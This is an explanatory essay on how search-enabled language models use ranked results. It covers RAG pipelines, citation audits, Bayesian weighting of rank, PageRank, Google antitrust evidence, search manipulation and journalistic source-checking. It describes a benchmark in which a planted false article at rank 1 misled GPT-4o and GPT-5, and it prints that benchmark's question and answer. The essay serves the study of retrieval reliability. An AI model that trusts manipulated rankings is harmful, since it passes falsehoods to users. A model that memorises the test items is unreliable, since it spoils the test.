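# Search rankings as a sign of credibility: how language models weigh retrieved sources, and how they should

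## How a search ranking reaches an assistant's answer

Large language models produce text from patterns learned from a very large body of writing. Assistants built on them, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, can also search the web. When a user asks a question, they can fetch documents, add text from them to the model's input and use it to write an answer. Engineers call this method retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). A search agent is a model that also writes its own queries, chooses which results to open and decides when to stop.

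An earlier system sets the order in which documents reach the model. That system may be a search engine or a reranker, a second program that sorts the engine's results again. This order is the upstream ranking, and a document's place in it is its rank position, with rank 1 at the top. Even a false document can reach rank 1 because it matches the words of the query, because it is popular, or because its owner knows how to manipulate the engine's results. An assistant that believes a claim more because it came first in the list is trusting the ranking system without checking what the ranking measured. This can be called "borrowed trust", which is a descriptive label and not an established technical term.

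### From the question to the list of results

*Synthetic Web* (Shah and Ozgur, 2026) tests models on a small artificial web of invented publishers, laws and events, so that they have to search for answers and can't recall them from training. In one question, models must find the maximum penalty per violation under the fictitious Agent Accountability Act of 2026 for deploying an autonomous agent without a licence in regulated financial markets. The correct answer in that world is $2.5 million.

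A commercial assistant usually chooses first whether to search, and if it answers from memory, the search ranking plays no part. *Sources of Truth* (2026), an audit of the citations in AI answers about mental health, sent 380 requests to each of three models with search switched on. OpenAI's gpt-5.4-mini searched for 50.3% of them, and Google's gemini-3.5-flash returned search data for 88.2%. Perplexity's Sonar searched every time because it cannot skip the search.

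If the model searches, it first turns the question into queries. Chen and Koudas (2026), in *What Drives AI Citations?*, replayed 651 commercial questions through ChatGPT's programming interface, using a small model, GPT-5.4 nano. The model split each question into about four keyword queries and kept only 43% of the question's words. It added the current year to 23% of its queries and a brand the user had not named to 28%. Two runs of the same question on the same day produced queries that overlapped by 2.7%. So the top-ranked result is, at best, the closest fit to a query the model wrote, which may differ a good deal from what the user asked.

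The query then goes to an index of pages that the search engine collected in advance. Google divides the work into crawling (downloading pages), indexing (analysing and storing them) and serving (matching a query to the stored pages). Shah and Ozgur's engine ranks its stored articles by combining two scores, one for words shared with the query and one for similarity of meaning. That order reflects only relevance to the topic. Commercial engines also use other signals, such as links from prominent sites.

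Reranking is optional, but it can change the order of results considerably. In the replays by Chen and Koudas, one search call sent about four queries, then pooled the results and reranked them into a single list. That order differed from what a person would get from a public search engine. Across all the queries behind an answer, 97% of the pages that ChatGPT retrieved were missing from Google's top 50 and 99% from Bing's top 30. Google's rankings are therefore a poor guide to what the model received.

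In Shah and Ozgur's set-up, the assistant receives a list of ten entries, each with a title, a domain name and a snippet, a short extract shown before anyone opens the page. For the question about the penalty, the first entry is a legislative summary, the second a news report that quotes enforcement guidance from the Treasury, and the third a longer analysis in a policy journal. All of them give the figure of $2.5 million.

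### From the list to the answer

In many systems the model now picks which pages to read. OpenAI documents three actions for its reasoning models: searching, opening a page, and finding text within a page. How much the model chooses depends on the mode, according to Microsoft, which offers OpenAI's models through its cloud service. Without reasoning, the model passes the user's query straight to the search tool and bases its answer on the top-ranked sources. With reasoning, it looks at the results and decides whether to keep searching, and in "deep research" mode it opens and reads many pages over several minutes.

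Other systems have no separate opening step. According to *Web search tool*, Anthropic's documentation for search in Claude, the basic version loads every search result into the model's input. In newer versions, Claude can write and run code to filter the results first, so only the parts it selects reach the input. OpenAI lets developers set how much text from the results reaches the model, from low to high.

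The model then writes its answer and attaches citations. Anthropic returns up to 150 characters of the cited text with each citation, and Google links each segment of a Gemini answer to numbered sources. The model cites only a small part of what the search retrieves. In Chen and Koudas's replays, ChatGPT consulted 26 pages per question on average and cited three. In *Understanding ChatGPT Citations*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recorded the data stream behind ChatGPT's website and found that the GPT-5.5 Instant setting retrieved about 23 main pages per run and cited between six and seven. GPT-5.4 Thinking, which they tested on a smaller set of questions, issued nearly 12 queries per run, retrieved about 74 pages and cited about eight. Their citation count includes supporting pages attached to a selected reference, even where the user does not see them separately.

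A citation shows that the model selected a page, but citation counts do not measure how much confidence the model assigns to the claim on that page.

### A sequence without scores

The model has no access to the index or to the calculations of the search engine and reranker. The ranking reaches it only as the order of the results list, and then as the order of the page texts in its input. If the model opens pages one at a time, the second order depends partly on which pages it chooses to open first. If code filters the results first, whether the original order is kept depends on the code.

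The result fields that Anthropic documents are the page's address, title, date of last update and content, with no field for a score. Shah and Ozgur's tool returns no score either. A ranker normally computes a score for every document, but these systems pass on the order of the results without the scores.

Giving the model only the order of the results loses a lot of information. Suppose a ranker scores three pages 0.91, 0.90 and 0.35. The top two are practically tied and the third is far behind, but the model would receive the same list if the scores were 0.91, 0.40 and 0.39. It also isn't told whether a page scored well because it matched the query, was recent or had many links. The model therefore has little basis for deciding how much weight to give rank.

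### Retrieval, opening and belief

Rank can affect an answer in three ways. It determines which pages the model retrieves. If a search returns ten results, the model won't see an article at rank 11 unless another query returns it. Rank also influences which of the listed pages the model opens, and it may influence how much the model believes a page it has read. Only the effect on belief is borrowed trust in the strict sense. A model that reads one page and repeats its claim may do so because it has seen no other claim, rather than because the page ranked highly.

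Usage data do not separate these effects. In the lists that Chen and Koudas collected, ChatGPT cited 43.8% of the pages at rank 1, 12.2% of those at ranks 6 to 10 and 3.5% of those at ranks 11 to 20. The decline may reflect deference to rank, a better fit between the top pages and the question, or both. Jiang and colleagues found a much weaker link between rank and citation on ChatGPT's website, where the GPT-5.5 Instant setting still cited 19% of the candidates beyond position 15. Retrieval also depends a good deal on chance. When Jiang and colleagues put the same question to that setting 20 times, 44.5% of the candidate pages appeared in only one run.

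The question about the penalty shows why the distinction matters. In a second version of the test, Shah and Ozgur put a false article at rank 1 and left the truthful ones below it. The false article gave the penalty as $8.7 million, cited a compliance review that does not exist, and dismissed the $2.5 million figure as a widespread error. In one typical run, GPT-4o searched once, read only that article and answered $8.7 million with 90% confidence. Not opening a second page is enough to explain that mistake. In some runs, GPT-5 read five or six articles, including truthful ones, and still answered $8.7 million. This was a knowledge conflict, in which retrieved documents contradict each other or what the model learned in training. The false article's rank may have influenced the answer, but so may its text, which included an explanation of why the other sources were supposedly wrong.

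To tell these effects apart, an experimenter has to put the same documents in the model's input and change only their order. Any resulting change in the output is a position effect. A position effect doesn't prove that the model trusts a document more because it ranks higher, since the model might make better use of text that comes early in its input. Longer result lists and reading more pages help with the effects of ranking on retrieval and opening, but they don't help when a model reads every page and then sides with the first.

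### What a rank is worth as evidence

Reliability is how often a source's claims are true. Credibility is how believable a source or claim appears to whoever judges it. The two can differ, as with the article containing the $8.7 million figure, which was credible to GPT-5 but wrong. Psychologists use the term epistemic vigilance for the mental checks by which people guard against being misinformed. Some checks are on the speaker (is this person competent and honest?) and others are on the content (does this fit with what I know, and does it hold together?). Lateral reading, in which a reader leaves a page to learn what others say about its source before reading it closely, is a check on the speaker. Looking for independent support, meaning agreement between sources that did not get the claim from each other or from a common origin, is a check on the content. A search rank is a third party's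 sorting of the page, separate from both speaker and content, and it deserves weight only so far as the sorting tracks truth.

Probability theory makes this exact. The likelihood ratio of a piece of evidence is how many times more probable that evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. For a claim that one source makes, on a page at a given rank:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio of the source's assertion × likelihood ratio of the rank, given the source

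Suppose the assistant starts with even odds, 1 to 1, that a claim is true. The source multiplies those odds by 4, for instance because it would publish the claim 80% of the time if the claim were true and 20% of the time if it were false. Ranking first multiplies them by another 1.5. The odds are now 1 × 4 × 1.5 = 6, or 6 to 1, which is a probability of 6/7, about 86%.

Most of the difficulty is in the words "given the source". The ratio for the rank must measure only what the rank adds for someone who already knows who published the page. Google's *How results are automatically generated* explains that links from other prominent websites are one of the signs of trustworthiness that its ranking uses. If an assistant rates a publisher at 4 because it is prominent and well regarded, and a search engine puts the publisher's page first for the same reason, the page would have come first whether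 the claim was true or false. The ratio for the rank, given the source, is then exactly 1, so the odds stay at 4 to 1 and the right figure is 80%. An assistant that arrives at 86% has counted the publisher's reputation twice.

People make the same mistake. Suppose a recruiter puts an applicant at the top of a shortlist because of a glowing letter of reference. A manager who has already read the letter learns nothing new about the applicant from the shortlist, though it can easily feel like a second opinion.

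Partial overlap gives results in between. If the ranking contains a little information that the assistant lacks, and the rank multiplies the odds by 1.1 once the source is taken into account, the odds become 4.4 to 1 and the probability about 81%. The less the assistant knows about the source, the more information the rank can add. If the assistant has never come across the publisher and can give its word no weight, a rank that multiplies the odds by 1.5 would raise the probability from 50% to 60%.

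Manipulation can make a top ranking count against a claim. Suppose two equally good publishers have pages that give opposite answers, and a search engine free of manipulation ranks the correct page first 60% of the time. The ratio for rank 1 is then 60/40, or 1.5. If someone forces the false page to the top in one out of six searches, each page comes first half the time, and rank 1 is no evidence either way. If they do it in one out of four, the correct page comes first in only 45% of searches, and the ratio drops to about 0.82. A top-ranked claim from a source with a ratio of 4 then deserves 77% confidence, less than the 80% the assistant would give it by ignoring the order. If the assistant keeps multiplying by 1.5, it will still arrive at 86%. The list gives no scores or reasons for its placements, so any warning of manipulation has to come from the source or the claim.

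## The case for deferring to the ranking

The case for deferring to the ranking is that it draws on evidence an assistant can't collect for itself. An assistant reads at most a few dozen pages for a typical question, and many of them come from publishers it knows little about. The search engine has compared those pages with billions of others and has a record of how earlier searchers reacted to them.

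### What the engine knows and the reader doesn't

The US antitrust case over Google's search business revealed many details of how Google ranks pages. According to the September 2025 remedies ruling (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 2025), Google crawls trillions of web pages. One of its ranking systems, Navboost, uses 13 months of queries and clicks from users worldwide, as much data as Microsoft's Bing receives in 17 years. The U.S. Department of Justice's slides for the case quote an internal Google document that describes the company as "a mechanism for transferring knowledge from each user to those who follow".

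A ranker can combine weak signals into strong evidence. Suppose it has ten signals that a page is accurate, and each multiplies the odds by only 1.1. If the signals are independent, together they multiply the odds by 1.1 to the power of 10, or about 2.6. That would raise a 50% chance that the page is accurate to 72%. A reader couldn't reach that estimate by looking at the page, because most of the signals aren't on it.

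The best-known account of this kind of reliance is a 2012 article in *Metaphilosophy* by the philosopher Thomas Simpson, who argues that a search engine acts as a "surrogate expert". Someone with a tax problem might ask a friend in accounting which adviser to see. The friend doesn't solve the problem but knows who is likely to. A search engine plays the same role by directing users to pages that supply testimony, rather than supplying it itself.

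The Institute of Network Cultures' *Evaluating Google as an Epistemic Tool* (2012), a commentary with the same title as Simpson's article, lists the standards a good stand-in has to meet. The engine should find the relevant pages and leave out the rest (recall and precision), get the searcher to a relevant page quickly (timeliness), and put credible sources first, which Simpson calls authority prioritisation. It should also be objective, meaning that its order reflects a defensible judgement of how relevant the available reports are. Authority prioritisation matters most here, because if an engine does it well, a high rank is evidence that a source is worth believing.

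So the argument is conditional, and Simpson doubted that the condition held. Simpson's main objection in the article is that personalised results show people what they already believe, so that only "epistemic saints" who always look for opposing views escape the effect. In an earlier talk, *Google, Crowds and Mobs* (2011), Simpson argued that ranking by past users' behaviour works well for everyday searches but serves specialists badly, because they end up following "foolish mobs" rather than a wise crowd.

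There is also a dispute about what a search engine's ranking testifies to. The Institute of Network Cultures commentary holds that the engine can testify only that a page is considered a good informant. *Google Told Me So!*, a philosophy paper from 2022, treats the ordering of results as itself a form of testimony. On either reading, the ranking is at most a recommendation of a source, and it doesn't indicate whether the penalty in Shah and Ozgur's invented law is $2.5 million or $8.7 million.

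The practical argument for deferring to the ranking assumes only that rank has some connection with usefulness. If it does, the top three pages are a better choice than a random three for an assistant with time to read only three out of ten. This justifies reading in rank order, but believing the first page over the second after reading both would require a connection between rank and truth.

Assistants already depend on the ranking. A Microsoft witness in the antitrust case testified that generative AI products treat search results as fact, so the quality of the results directly affects the quality of the answers. Another witness said Microsoft's Copilot relies heavily on how Bing ranks its results.

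### What goes into a ranking

Google's engineers use the word "topicality" for how well a page fits a query. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *February 18, 2025 Call with Google Engineer HJ Kim* (2025), a set of call notes released as an exhibit, Kim names the three main ingredients of topicality: links from other pages, the terms in the page's own text, and how long past users stayed on the page before going back to the results. The match between query and text has no bearing on truth, so a page that gives the penalty as $8.7 million matches the question just as well as one that gives $2.5 million.

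Links carry more information. Brin and Page, in *The Anatomy of a Large-Scale Hypertextual Web Search Engine* (1998), introduced Google as a university prototype and described PageRank, its method of scoring pages by their incoming links. A link from a high-scoring page counts for more, and a page that links to many others divides its influence among them. The formula is:

PR(A) = (1 − d) + d × (PR(T1)/C(T1) + ... + PR(Tn)/C(Tn))

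T1 to Tn are the pages that link to page A, and C(T1) is the number of links going out of T1. The damping factor d is usually 0.85.

In an example web of three pages, a news report links to a trade blog and to a legislative summary. The blog links to the summary, and the summary links back to the news report. Every page starts with a score of 1. In the first round, the summary receives half of the news report's score and all of the blog's, so its new score is 0.15 + 0.85 × (0.5 + 1) = 1.425. Repeating the calculation with the new scores eventually brings them to fixed values.

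| Page | Incoming links | Start | After one round | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legislative summary | News report, blog | 1 | 1.425 | 1.19 |
| News report | Summary | 1 | 1.000 | 1.16 |
| Trade blog | News report | 1 | 0.575 | 0.64 |

The news report has only one incoming link, but that link comes from the summary, the highest-scoring page, which links to nothing else. Brin and Page explain the scores by imagining a "random surfer" who keeps clicking links and occasionally jumps to a random page. Here the surfer would spend about 40% of the time on the summary, 39% on the news report and 21% on the blog.

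PageRank is indirect evidence of a page's accuracy, because people tend to link to pages they have found useful, and a page that well-regarded sites cite has passed some kind of inspection. But the formula counts a link that ridicules a page the same as one that recommends it. If the owner of the summary changed the penalty from $2.5 million to $8.7 million, all three scores would stay the same until other people noticed and changed their links.

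Clicks are a different kind of evidence, with limits that Google's staff have frankly acknowledged. In an internal presentation released as an exhibit in the case, Google (2023) wrote, "We do not understand documents. We fake it." The company watches how people react to a page and treats a positive reaction as a sign that the page is good. Another exhibit from Google (2023) notes that the logs contain no explicit judgements of quality. Engineers start with a small set of results they already know to be good or bad, see how users behave with each, and then look for the same behaviour elsewhere. A further Google presentation calls the association between user behaviour and result quality "tenuous" and says it takes a lot of traffic to draw conclusions.

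Whether clicks track truth depends on whether searchers can spot a mistake. Someone who follows wrong instructions for fixing a printer finds out within minutes and goes back to the results to try another page. But someone who reads the false claim that the penalty is $8.7 million has no reason to go back, and may even stay longer if the page answers the question more neatly than an accurate one. The court, as quoted in Search Engine Roundtable's *New Court Docs* (2025), said user data provides "a strong proxy for users' intent", which concerns what people want rather than whether a page is true.

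Freshness helps when the answer changes over time, as with an election count or the current holder of an office. For a settled historical question, a newer page has no such advantage and has had less time to be corrected.

Site quality is the ranking signal closest to truth. Kim's notes describe Google's quality score, Q*, as its notion of trustworthiness and call it "incredibly important". PageRank, which now measures a page's distance from a known good source, feeds into it. The score is mostly static and depends largely on the site, not the query. It can therefore help tell a government agency from a content mill, but it can't separate a site's one wrong article from its thousand correct ones. An assistant is also most likely to double-count this part of the ranking, since it can see who published the page.

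Human judgement of accuracy also enters through the people Google pays to rate search results. Under Google's *General Guidelines* (2025), these raters consider whether an informational page is factually accurate and, on "Your Money or Your Life" topics such as medical advice, whether it also agrees with well-established expert consensus. They must research the website's reputation using independent sources and be sceptical of the website's claims about itself. The guidelines put trust above experience, expertise and authority, because a page can seem to have all three and still be a scam.

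Google uses these ratings to measure how well its search works and as examples of helpful and unhelpful results, not to move individual pages up or down. Google's *An overview of our rater guidelines for Search* describes a typical test, in which a rater compares results from the current system with results from a proposed change. Accuracy therefore influences which ranking systems Google adopts, but usually nobody has checked the page that ranks first for a given query.

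Google combines more than 100 raw signals into a few top-level ones, then combines those into a single score that determines the order of results, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's notes, *January 31, 2025 Call with Google Engineer Pandu Nayak* (2025). The order alone doesn't show which signals put a page first.

### Rankings inside a RAG system

The case for deference is weaker for many of the lists that language models receive. RAG often begins with a dense retriever, a model that turns the query and each document into vectors, which are lists of numbers that represent their meaning. It scores each document by taking the dot product of the two vectors, which means multiplying them element by element and adding up the results.

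With vectors of only two numbers, the query about the penalty might be (0.8, 0.6). A page that gives the correct figure might be (0.70, 0.70), which scores 0.8 × 0.70 + 0.6 × 0.70 = 0.980. A page that is identical except for the false figure might be (0.71, 0.69), which scores 0.982 and comes first. Real vectors have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but the scoring works the same way. The score measures closeness in meaning, and two pages about the same penalty are close in meaning even if they contradict each other. A reranker typically reads the query and a document together, which gives a better estimate of fit, but it still scores fit.

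A company that searches its own files this way often has no links, click history or human ratings to add. An outdated travel policy and its replacement may both closely match a question about hotel allowances, so their order in the results is almost no evidence of which policy is in force.

Web-scale systems fall somewhere in between. Google's RankEmbed is a dense retriever of this type, but Google trains it on search logs and scores from human raters, so its results may reflect some of the raters' judgement of quality. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia found that Google grounds its Gemini models (supplies them with outside information) through a system called FastSearch, which is based on RankEmbed. FastSearch is quicker than ordinary Google Search because it retrieves fewer documents, but its results are worse than the fully ranked ones. Nayak said that RankEmbed does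 well on common queries but can do poorly on rare ones. An argument for trusting Google's ranking therefore doesn't automatically apply to the results Gemini receives.

### Does a higher rank mean a more accurate page?

Very few studies have measured accuracy at each rank, and the closest ones answer neighbouring questions.

*Evaluating search engines and large language models for answering health questions* (Fernández-Pichel, Pichel and Losada, 2025) tested four search engines and seven language models on 150 medical questions with known answers. The search engines answered 50% to 70% of the questions correctly and fell short largely because some results didn't address the question. The language models answered about 80% correctly without searching, and adding search results improved the smaller models' accuracy by up to 30%. Search results are therefore useful evidence for a model with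 little knowledge of a subject, but a model with more knowledge has less reason to change its answer to match them.

Evidence from product reviews weighs against deferring to the ranking. *Is Google Getting Worse?* (Bevendorff et al., 2024) tracked 7,392 product-review queries on Google, Bing and DuckDuckGo for a year. On average, higher-ranked pages were more heavily optimised for search engines, carried more affiliate links (which pay the site a commission on sales) and showed signs of lower text quality. Lower text quality does not necessarily mean lower accuracy, and product reviews attract more commercial manipulation than most subjects. Still, a high rank on these queries partly reflected efforts to rank well.

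Research on political searches has mostly measured partisan lean. Robertson and colleagues (2018), in *Auditing Partisan Audience Bias within Google Search*, collected results pages from 187 people and scored each website by the politics of its audience. Results near the bottom of the page leaned further left than those near the top. This shows that rank can be related to a site's audience, but the scores don't measure whether the pages were accurate.

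None of these studies measures how much rank adds once the source is known, which is the number an assistant needs. To measure it, researchers could collect pairs of pages from equally reliable publishers that give opposite answers to the same question, and count how often the engine puts the correct one first. A result of 50% would mean rank adds nothing, and 60% would give the likelihood ratio of 1.5 used earlier as an illustration. Until someone does this for a range of topics, any weight an assistant gives to rank is a guess.

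### Objections and replies

The obvious objection is that a relevant page can be false. Nayak's notes cite press reports that Google's top link for "did the Holocaust occur" led to a Holocaust denier. Defenders of deference can reply that Google then changed its systems to put reliable results first, and that its quality score and rater guidelines exist because relevance wasn't enough. This is a fair reply for prominent subjects, where mistakes draw attention and embarrass the company. It is weaker for a question like the penalty under an obscure statute, where a false top result could remain for years without anyone complaining.

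Pooling ten signals multiplies the odds by 2.6 only if the signals are independent, and clicks depend partly on rank. Google once had a signal that compared how often a link was clicked with how often it was shown. Nayak explained that the first link for "currency conversion" might be reasonable but no better than the second, and still get more clicks because of its position. Feeding those clicks back into the ranking would have kept it on top. An engineer corrected the signal for position, so the problem is treatable. But a million clicks influenced by an earlier ranking contain far less independent information than a million separate judgements.

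Search engine optimisation is a harder problem, because some people study the signals in order to imitate them. Brin and Page wrote in 1998 that companies already specialised in manipulating search engines for profit. Under their formula, this could take little effort. A new page with no incoming links has a score of 0.15. If it links only to one target, it passes on 0.85 × 0.15, or 0.1275. Someone who makes ten such pages can lift a worthless target from 0.15 to 1.425, above every page in the three-page example.

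Google later faced this problem on a large scale. Kim recalled content farms that paid students 50 cents an article and produced thousands of articles on each topic. Google set up a page-quality team in response, and the measure of distance from a known good source makes links from new pages much less useful to manipulators. The defence works some of the time. An assistant can't tell from a list of results whether manipulators are currently getting past it, and has most reason for caution on subjects where a high rank is worth money.

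In *Data Voids*, Michael Golebiewski of Microsoft and the researcher danah boyd (2019) call a search term a data void when the available material is scarce, missing or deeply problematic. One of their examples is Sutherland Springs, a small Texas town that few people had ever searched for before a mass shooting at its church in November 2017. In the first hours after such an event, searches surge before reporters have published much, and people who want to spread a false story can fill the gap. Others invent a phrase, publish pages that use it and encourage the public to search for it.

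Ranking offers little protection here because it is comparative. The best of ten bad pages still comes first, and it looks the same in the list as the best of ten good ones. The engine also has the least evidence in these cases. According to the slides that describe Google as faking its understanding, the method fails on documents that are new, recently changed or rarely shown. Assistants may face this problem more often than people do. The queries that ChatGPT wrote in Chen and Koudas's replays varied so much between runs that many may have little or no click history. The best defense of deference is therefore limited to questions that many people ask and where they would notice a wrong answer, and deference should weaken as a query gets rarer.

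Data voids can mislead even people who search to check a story. Aslett and colleagues (2024), in *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*, ran five experiments in which people judged whether news articles were true. In the first, people encouraged to search online were 19% more likely to rate a false or misleading article as true than those who were not. The researchers also recorded people's search results with a browser extension, and found the effect concentrated among those who got lower-quality results. People who pasted in the article's headline or web address were more likely to get such results.

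The experiments varied whether people searched, not the order of the results, so they don't show that anyone believed a page because it ranked first. A defender of rankings can fairly argue that the problem started with the query. A false story often has its own vocabulary, and a search using those words mainly finds pages that use them too. The wording of an assistant's query is therefore part of checking a claim. A search for the maximum penalty under the Act could return the legislative summary, whereas a search for "$8.7 million penalty" favors pages that contain the false figure.

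## The case for judging the source: methods from journalism

An assistant that has read that the penalty is $8.7 million could also search for the site that published the figure, to find out who runs it and how often it has been wrong. On this view, the assistant should work out who is making a claim before deciding how far to believe it. In the formula for posterior odds, it would be estimating the likelihood ratio of the source's assertion, which the earlier example simply set at 4.

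Journalists make this kind of estimate every day. They often have to publish within hours, relying on people whose claims they can't fully check. The large news agencies have written down what their staff should ask.

### What reporters ask about a source

Journalists judge a source first by how close it is to the event. Reuters (2015), in its journalism handbook, calls its own journalist or camera the best source on an event they witnessed. *When is it OK to use anonymous sources*, guidance from the Associated Press (AP), requires reporters to attribute any disputable fact that AP did not witness, gather or confirm itself. For the penalty in Shah and Ozgur's invented law, the closest source is the text of the Act, and the legislative summary is one step further away.

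Documents matter because other people can check them. A reporter who asked for the compliance review behind the $8.7 million figure would have found that the review doesn't exist.

Under Reuters' *Standards & Values*, reporters weigh an unnamed source's track record, position and motive, and cross-check the information wherever possible. The Online News Association's *Confidential sources* advises reporters to ask sources why they want anonymity. Sometimes the source turns out to have the information second-hand, or not to be sure enough of it to stand behind it.

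Reuters calls anonymous sources the weakest kind. A named source has something to lose by being wrong. AP (2024) allows anonymous material only if it is information rather than opinion, is vital to the report and is unavailable without granting anonymity. The source must also be reliable and in a position to have direct knowledge, and a manager must approve the material's use.

One way to judge an outlet is by its willingness to correct mistakes. Reuters promises to fix errors promptly and not to bury the correction in a later version of the story. Outlets that do this give outsiders a record of their mistakes, so a site that publishes many corrections may well be more reliable than one that publishes none.

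An assistant can't contact anyone, so it has to apply these tests to what the article discloses. News writing discloses a good deal. *Teaching media sourcing literacy through annotations* (2025), from Santa Clara University, describes a scheme for labelling news stories in which annotators mark each sourced statement as coming from a named person, a named organisation, an unnamed group, an anonymous source or a document. A model could apply the same labels, then judge both the publisher and the person or document behind a particular claim.

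### How fact-checkers judge an unfamiliar site

In *Lateral Reading*, Wineburg and McGrew (2017) watched 10 professional fact-checkers, 10 historians and 25 Stanford undergraduates judge live websites. The researchers chose historians because they evaluate sources for a living. All participants described their thinking aloud and could leave the page to search the web.

In one task, participants had up to ten minutes to compare articles about school bullying from two medical organizations with similar names. The American Academy of Pediatrics has 64,000 members and publishes the field's leading journal. The American College of Pediatricians has an estimated 200 to 500 members and broke away from the Academy in 2002 over adoption by same-sex couples.

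Another task used an article on minimumwage.com arguing that higher wages would raise food prices and reduce jobs. The site names the Employment Policies Institute, a nonprofit research organisation, as its parent. It doesn't disclose that both are the work of Berman and Company, a public relations firm that lobbies for restaurants and hotels.

For the last task, participants had five minutes to find out who paid the legal costs of nine California students who had sued over teacher tenure. The answer was David Welch, a Silicon Valley entrepreneur.

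| Result | Fact-checkers | Historians | Students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessment of the College's site (0 to 2) | 2.0 | 0.7 | 0.16 |
| Assessment of the Academy's site (0 to 2) | 2.0 | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| Who is behind minimumwage.com, before any hint (0 to 4) | 3.3 | 1.3 | 0.52 |
| Share who traced the site to Berman, with or without a hint | 100% | 60% | 40% |
| Who paid for the lawsuit, and how well verified (0 to 4) | 3.6 | 2.4 | 2.3 |
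| Average time to find Welch's name | 2 min 8 s | 2 min 1 s | 1 min 42 s |

All the fact-checkers judged the Academy more reliable, while five historians gave no clear answer and 60% of the students preferred the College. Most historians and students had looked for signs of quality on the page itself, such as the logo, the .org address and the scientific-looking abstract. Seven historians mentioned the list of references. Anyone who wants to look credible can supply all of these.

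Fact-checkers left the College's page after 32 seconds on average. One stayed for eight seconds, searched for the organisation's name, and came back to the article only after learning why the group had formed. This method, called lateral reading, let the fact-checkers learn more about a page while spending less time on it.

The fact-checkers also treated search rankings with suspicion, knowing that site owners can manipulate them. While investigating minimumwage.com, one fact-checker skipped the first four results for the Employment Policies Institute and chose the fifth, a SourceWatch entry that described the institute as a front group. Another, looking for the lawsuit's funder, skipped the top three results because all were affiliated with Welch's organisation. She spent nearly 20 seconds reading snippets before opening anything, then chose Wikipedia and three news organisations. Wineburg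 and McGrew call this habit "click restraint". The fact-checkers sometimes read through to the second or third page of results.

Students often clicked on the first results without giving a reason. In an earlier study that Wineburg and McGrew describe, Hargittai and colleagues observed more than a hundred college students and found that the higher Google ranked a site, the more reliable the students thought it was.

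A primary document is the best evidence only on the questions it covers. One historian, for example, went straight to the original court brief and read it for nearly three minutes, but the brief never mentioned Welch.

The study was small, and the researchers picked both the sites and the scoring rules. Researchers have since tested whether other people can learn the method. The education site Edutopia describes a trial with 499 high school students, half of whom had six 50-minute lessons in lateral reading. Those students improved more at judging online sources than the others did.

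*Judging a text by its author* (Fendt, Muth and Edelsbrunner, 2025) combined 64 controlled studies of lessons in judging sources. Of the four approaches compared, lateral reading had the largest effects. The average gain across all four was 0.42 standard deviations, which would put a typical trained person ahead of about 66% of untrained people. But the expected range for a new study was −0.33 to 1.17, so some lessons may have no effect or even do harm.

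A single lesson probably isn't enough. In *Investigating the long-term impact of misinformation interventions in upper secondary education*, Nygren and Efimova (2025) tested 459 Swedish students three months after their classes had tried a fact-checking workshop, a game about misinformation, or neither. Neither activity had significantly improved their judgement of news, and students from the workshop didn't report using verification tools more often. Forgetting is less of a problem for an assistant, since a developer can repeat the instruction with every question. Nygren and Efimova also cite research in which people who knew little about a topic read laterally and ended up relying on low-quality sites, and an assistant could do the same.

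### Scores for whole websites

Reading laterally about every publisher takes time, but several organisations offer ready-made judgements. NewsGuard, founded in 2018, employs journalists to score news sites from 0 to 100. Its *Website Rating Process and Criteria*, updated in April 2026, sets out nine criteria, and a site gets either all the points for a criterion or none.

| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
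| Does not publish a significant level of false or egregiously misleading content | 22 |
| Gathers and presents information responsibly | 18 |
| Corrects errors effectively | 12.5 |
| Separates news from opinion | 12.5 |
| Avoids deceptive headlines | 10 |
| Discloses ownership and financing | 7.5 |
| Labels advertising | 7.5 |
| Reveals who is in charge | 5 |
| Names its writers, with contact or biographical details | 5 |

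NewsGuard's total score measures good practice, and only part of it concerns truth. A careful blogger who publishes nothing false but stays anonymous and has never issued a correction could lose 12.5 points for corrections and 17.5 for hiding the blog's owner, editor and writer, which leaves 70. A site that regularly publishes falsehoods fails the top two criteria, but if it does everything else properly, it still scores 60. NewsGuard labels both "Credible with Exceptions". In practice the second site would probably leave its false claims uncorrected too, which would lower its score to 47.5. Even so, an assistant checking whether a claim is true would do better to look at the individual criteria than at the total.

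The Journalism Trust Initiative, launched by Reporters Without Borders, assesses a newsroom's procedures. An outlet answers questions about its ownership, funding, editorial rules and handling of complaints, publishes the answers, and can have an outside auditor certify them. Certification shows that the outlet has these procedures and follows them, but it is only weak evidence about any one article.

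Wikipedia's volunteer editors keep a list of sources whose reliability they have repeatedly debated. Each entry summarises the debates and gives a verdict, from "generally reliable" to "deprecated", which means that editors should normally avoid the source. Verdicts can depend on the subject. For example, the list has rated Fox News's coverage of politics and science separately from the rest of its news, a distinction that a single score can't show.

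Raters of news sites mostly agree on which sites are better than others, but they differ on how strict to be. Lin, Lasser and colleagues (2023), in *High level of correspondence across different news domain quality rating sets*, compared six sets of ratings covering 11,520 websites. The correlations between pairs of sets ranged from 0.32 to 0.86, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. With a pass mark of 0.60 out of 1, 80% of the sites in a set rated by professional fact-checkers fail, compared with 29% of those rated by the company Ad Fontes Media, partly because the two groups rated different sites. Scores for the same site can also differ widely. Common Dreams, a left-wing news site, scored 0.75 with Media Bias/Fact Check and 0.03 with the fact-checkers.

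Agreement among raters is only partly reassuring, because they can share a bias, as Lin and colleagues acknowledge. According to InfluenceWatch, a project of a conservative research group, conservative critics accuse NewsGuard of favouring traditional newspapers. NewsGuard denies this. Complexity Science Hub's *NewsGuard study finds no bias against conservative news outlets* reports that the sites missing from the database don't lean systematically towards any ideology. Right-leaning American sites do score lower, which the researcher Lühring attributes to small partisan outlets that lack the editorial and transparency practices NewsGuard rewards. This explanation doesn't settle whether those practices are the right ones to reward.

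NewsGuard says leading AI companies and search engines already use its ratings data, which covers more than 35,000 sources. If a search engine already orders its results by such a rating, an assistant that applies the rating again counts it twice.

### Choosing between experts who disagree

Ratings and newsroom rules leave a harder problem, which is what to do when two apparently qualified sources contradict each other on a subject the reader doesn't understand. Goldman (2001), in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?*, a philosophy paper, lists five kinds of evidence that a layperson might use:

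- the arguments that each expert gives, including criticisms of the other;
- agreement from other experts;
- appraisals of the two by people qualified to judge them, including formal credentials;
- the experts' interests and biases;
- their past track records.

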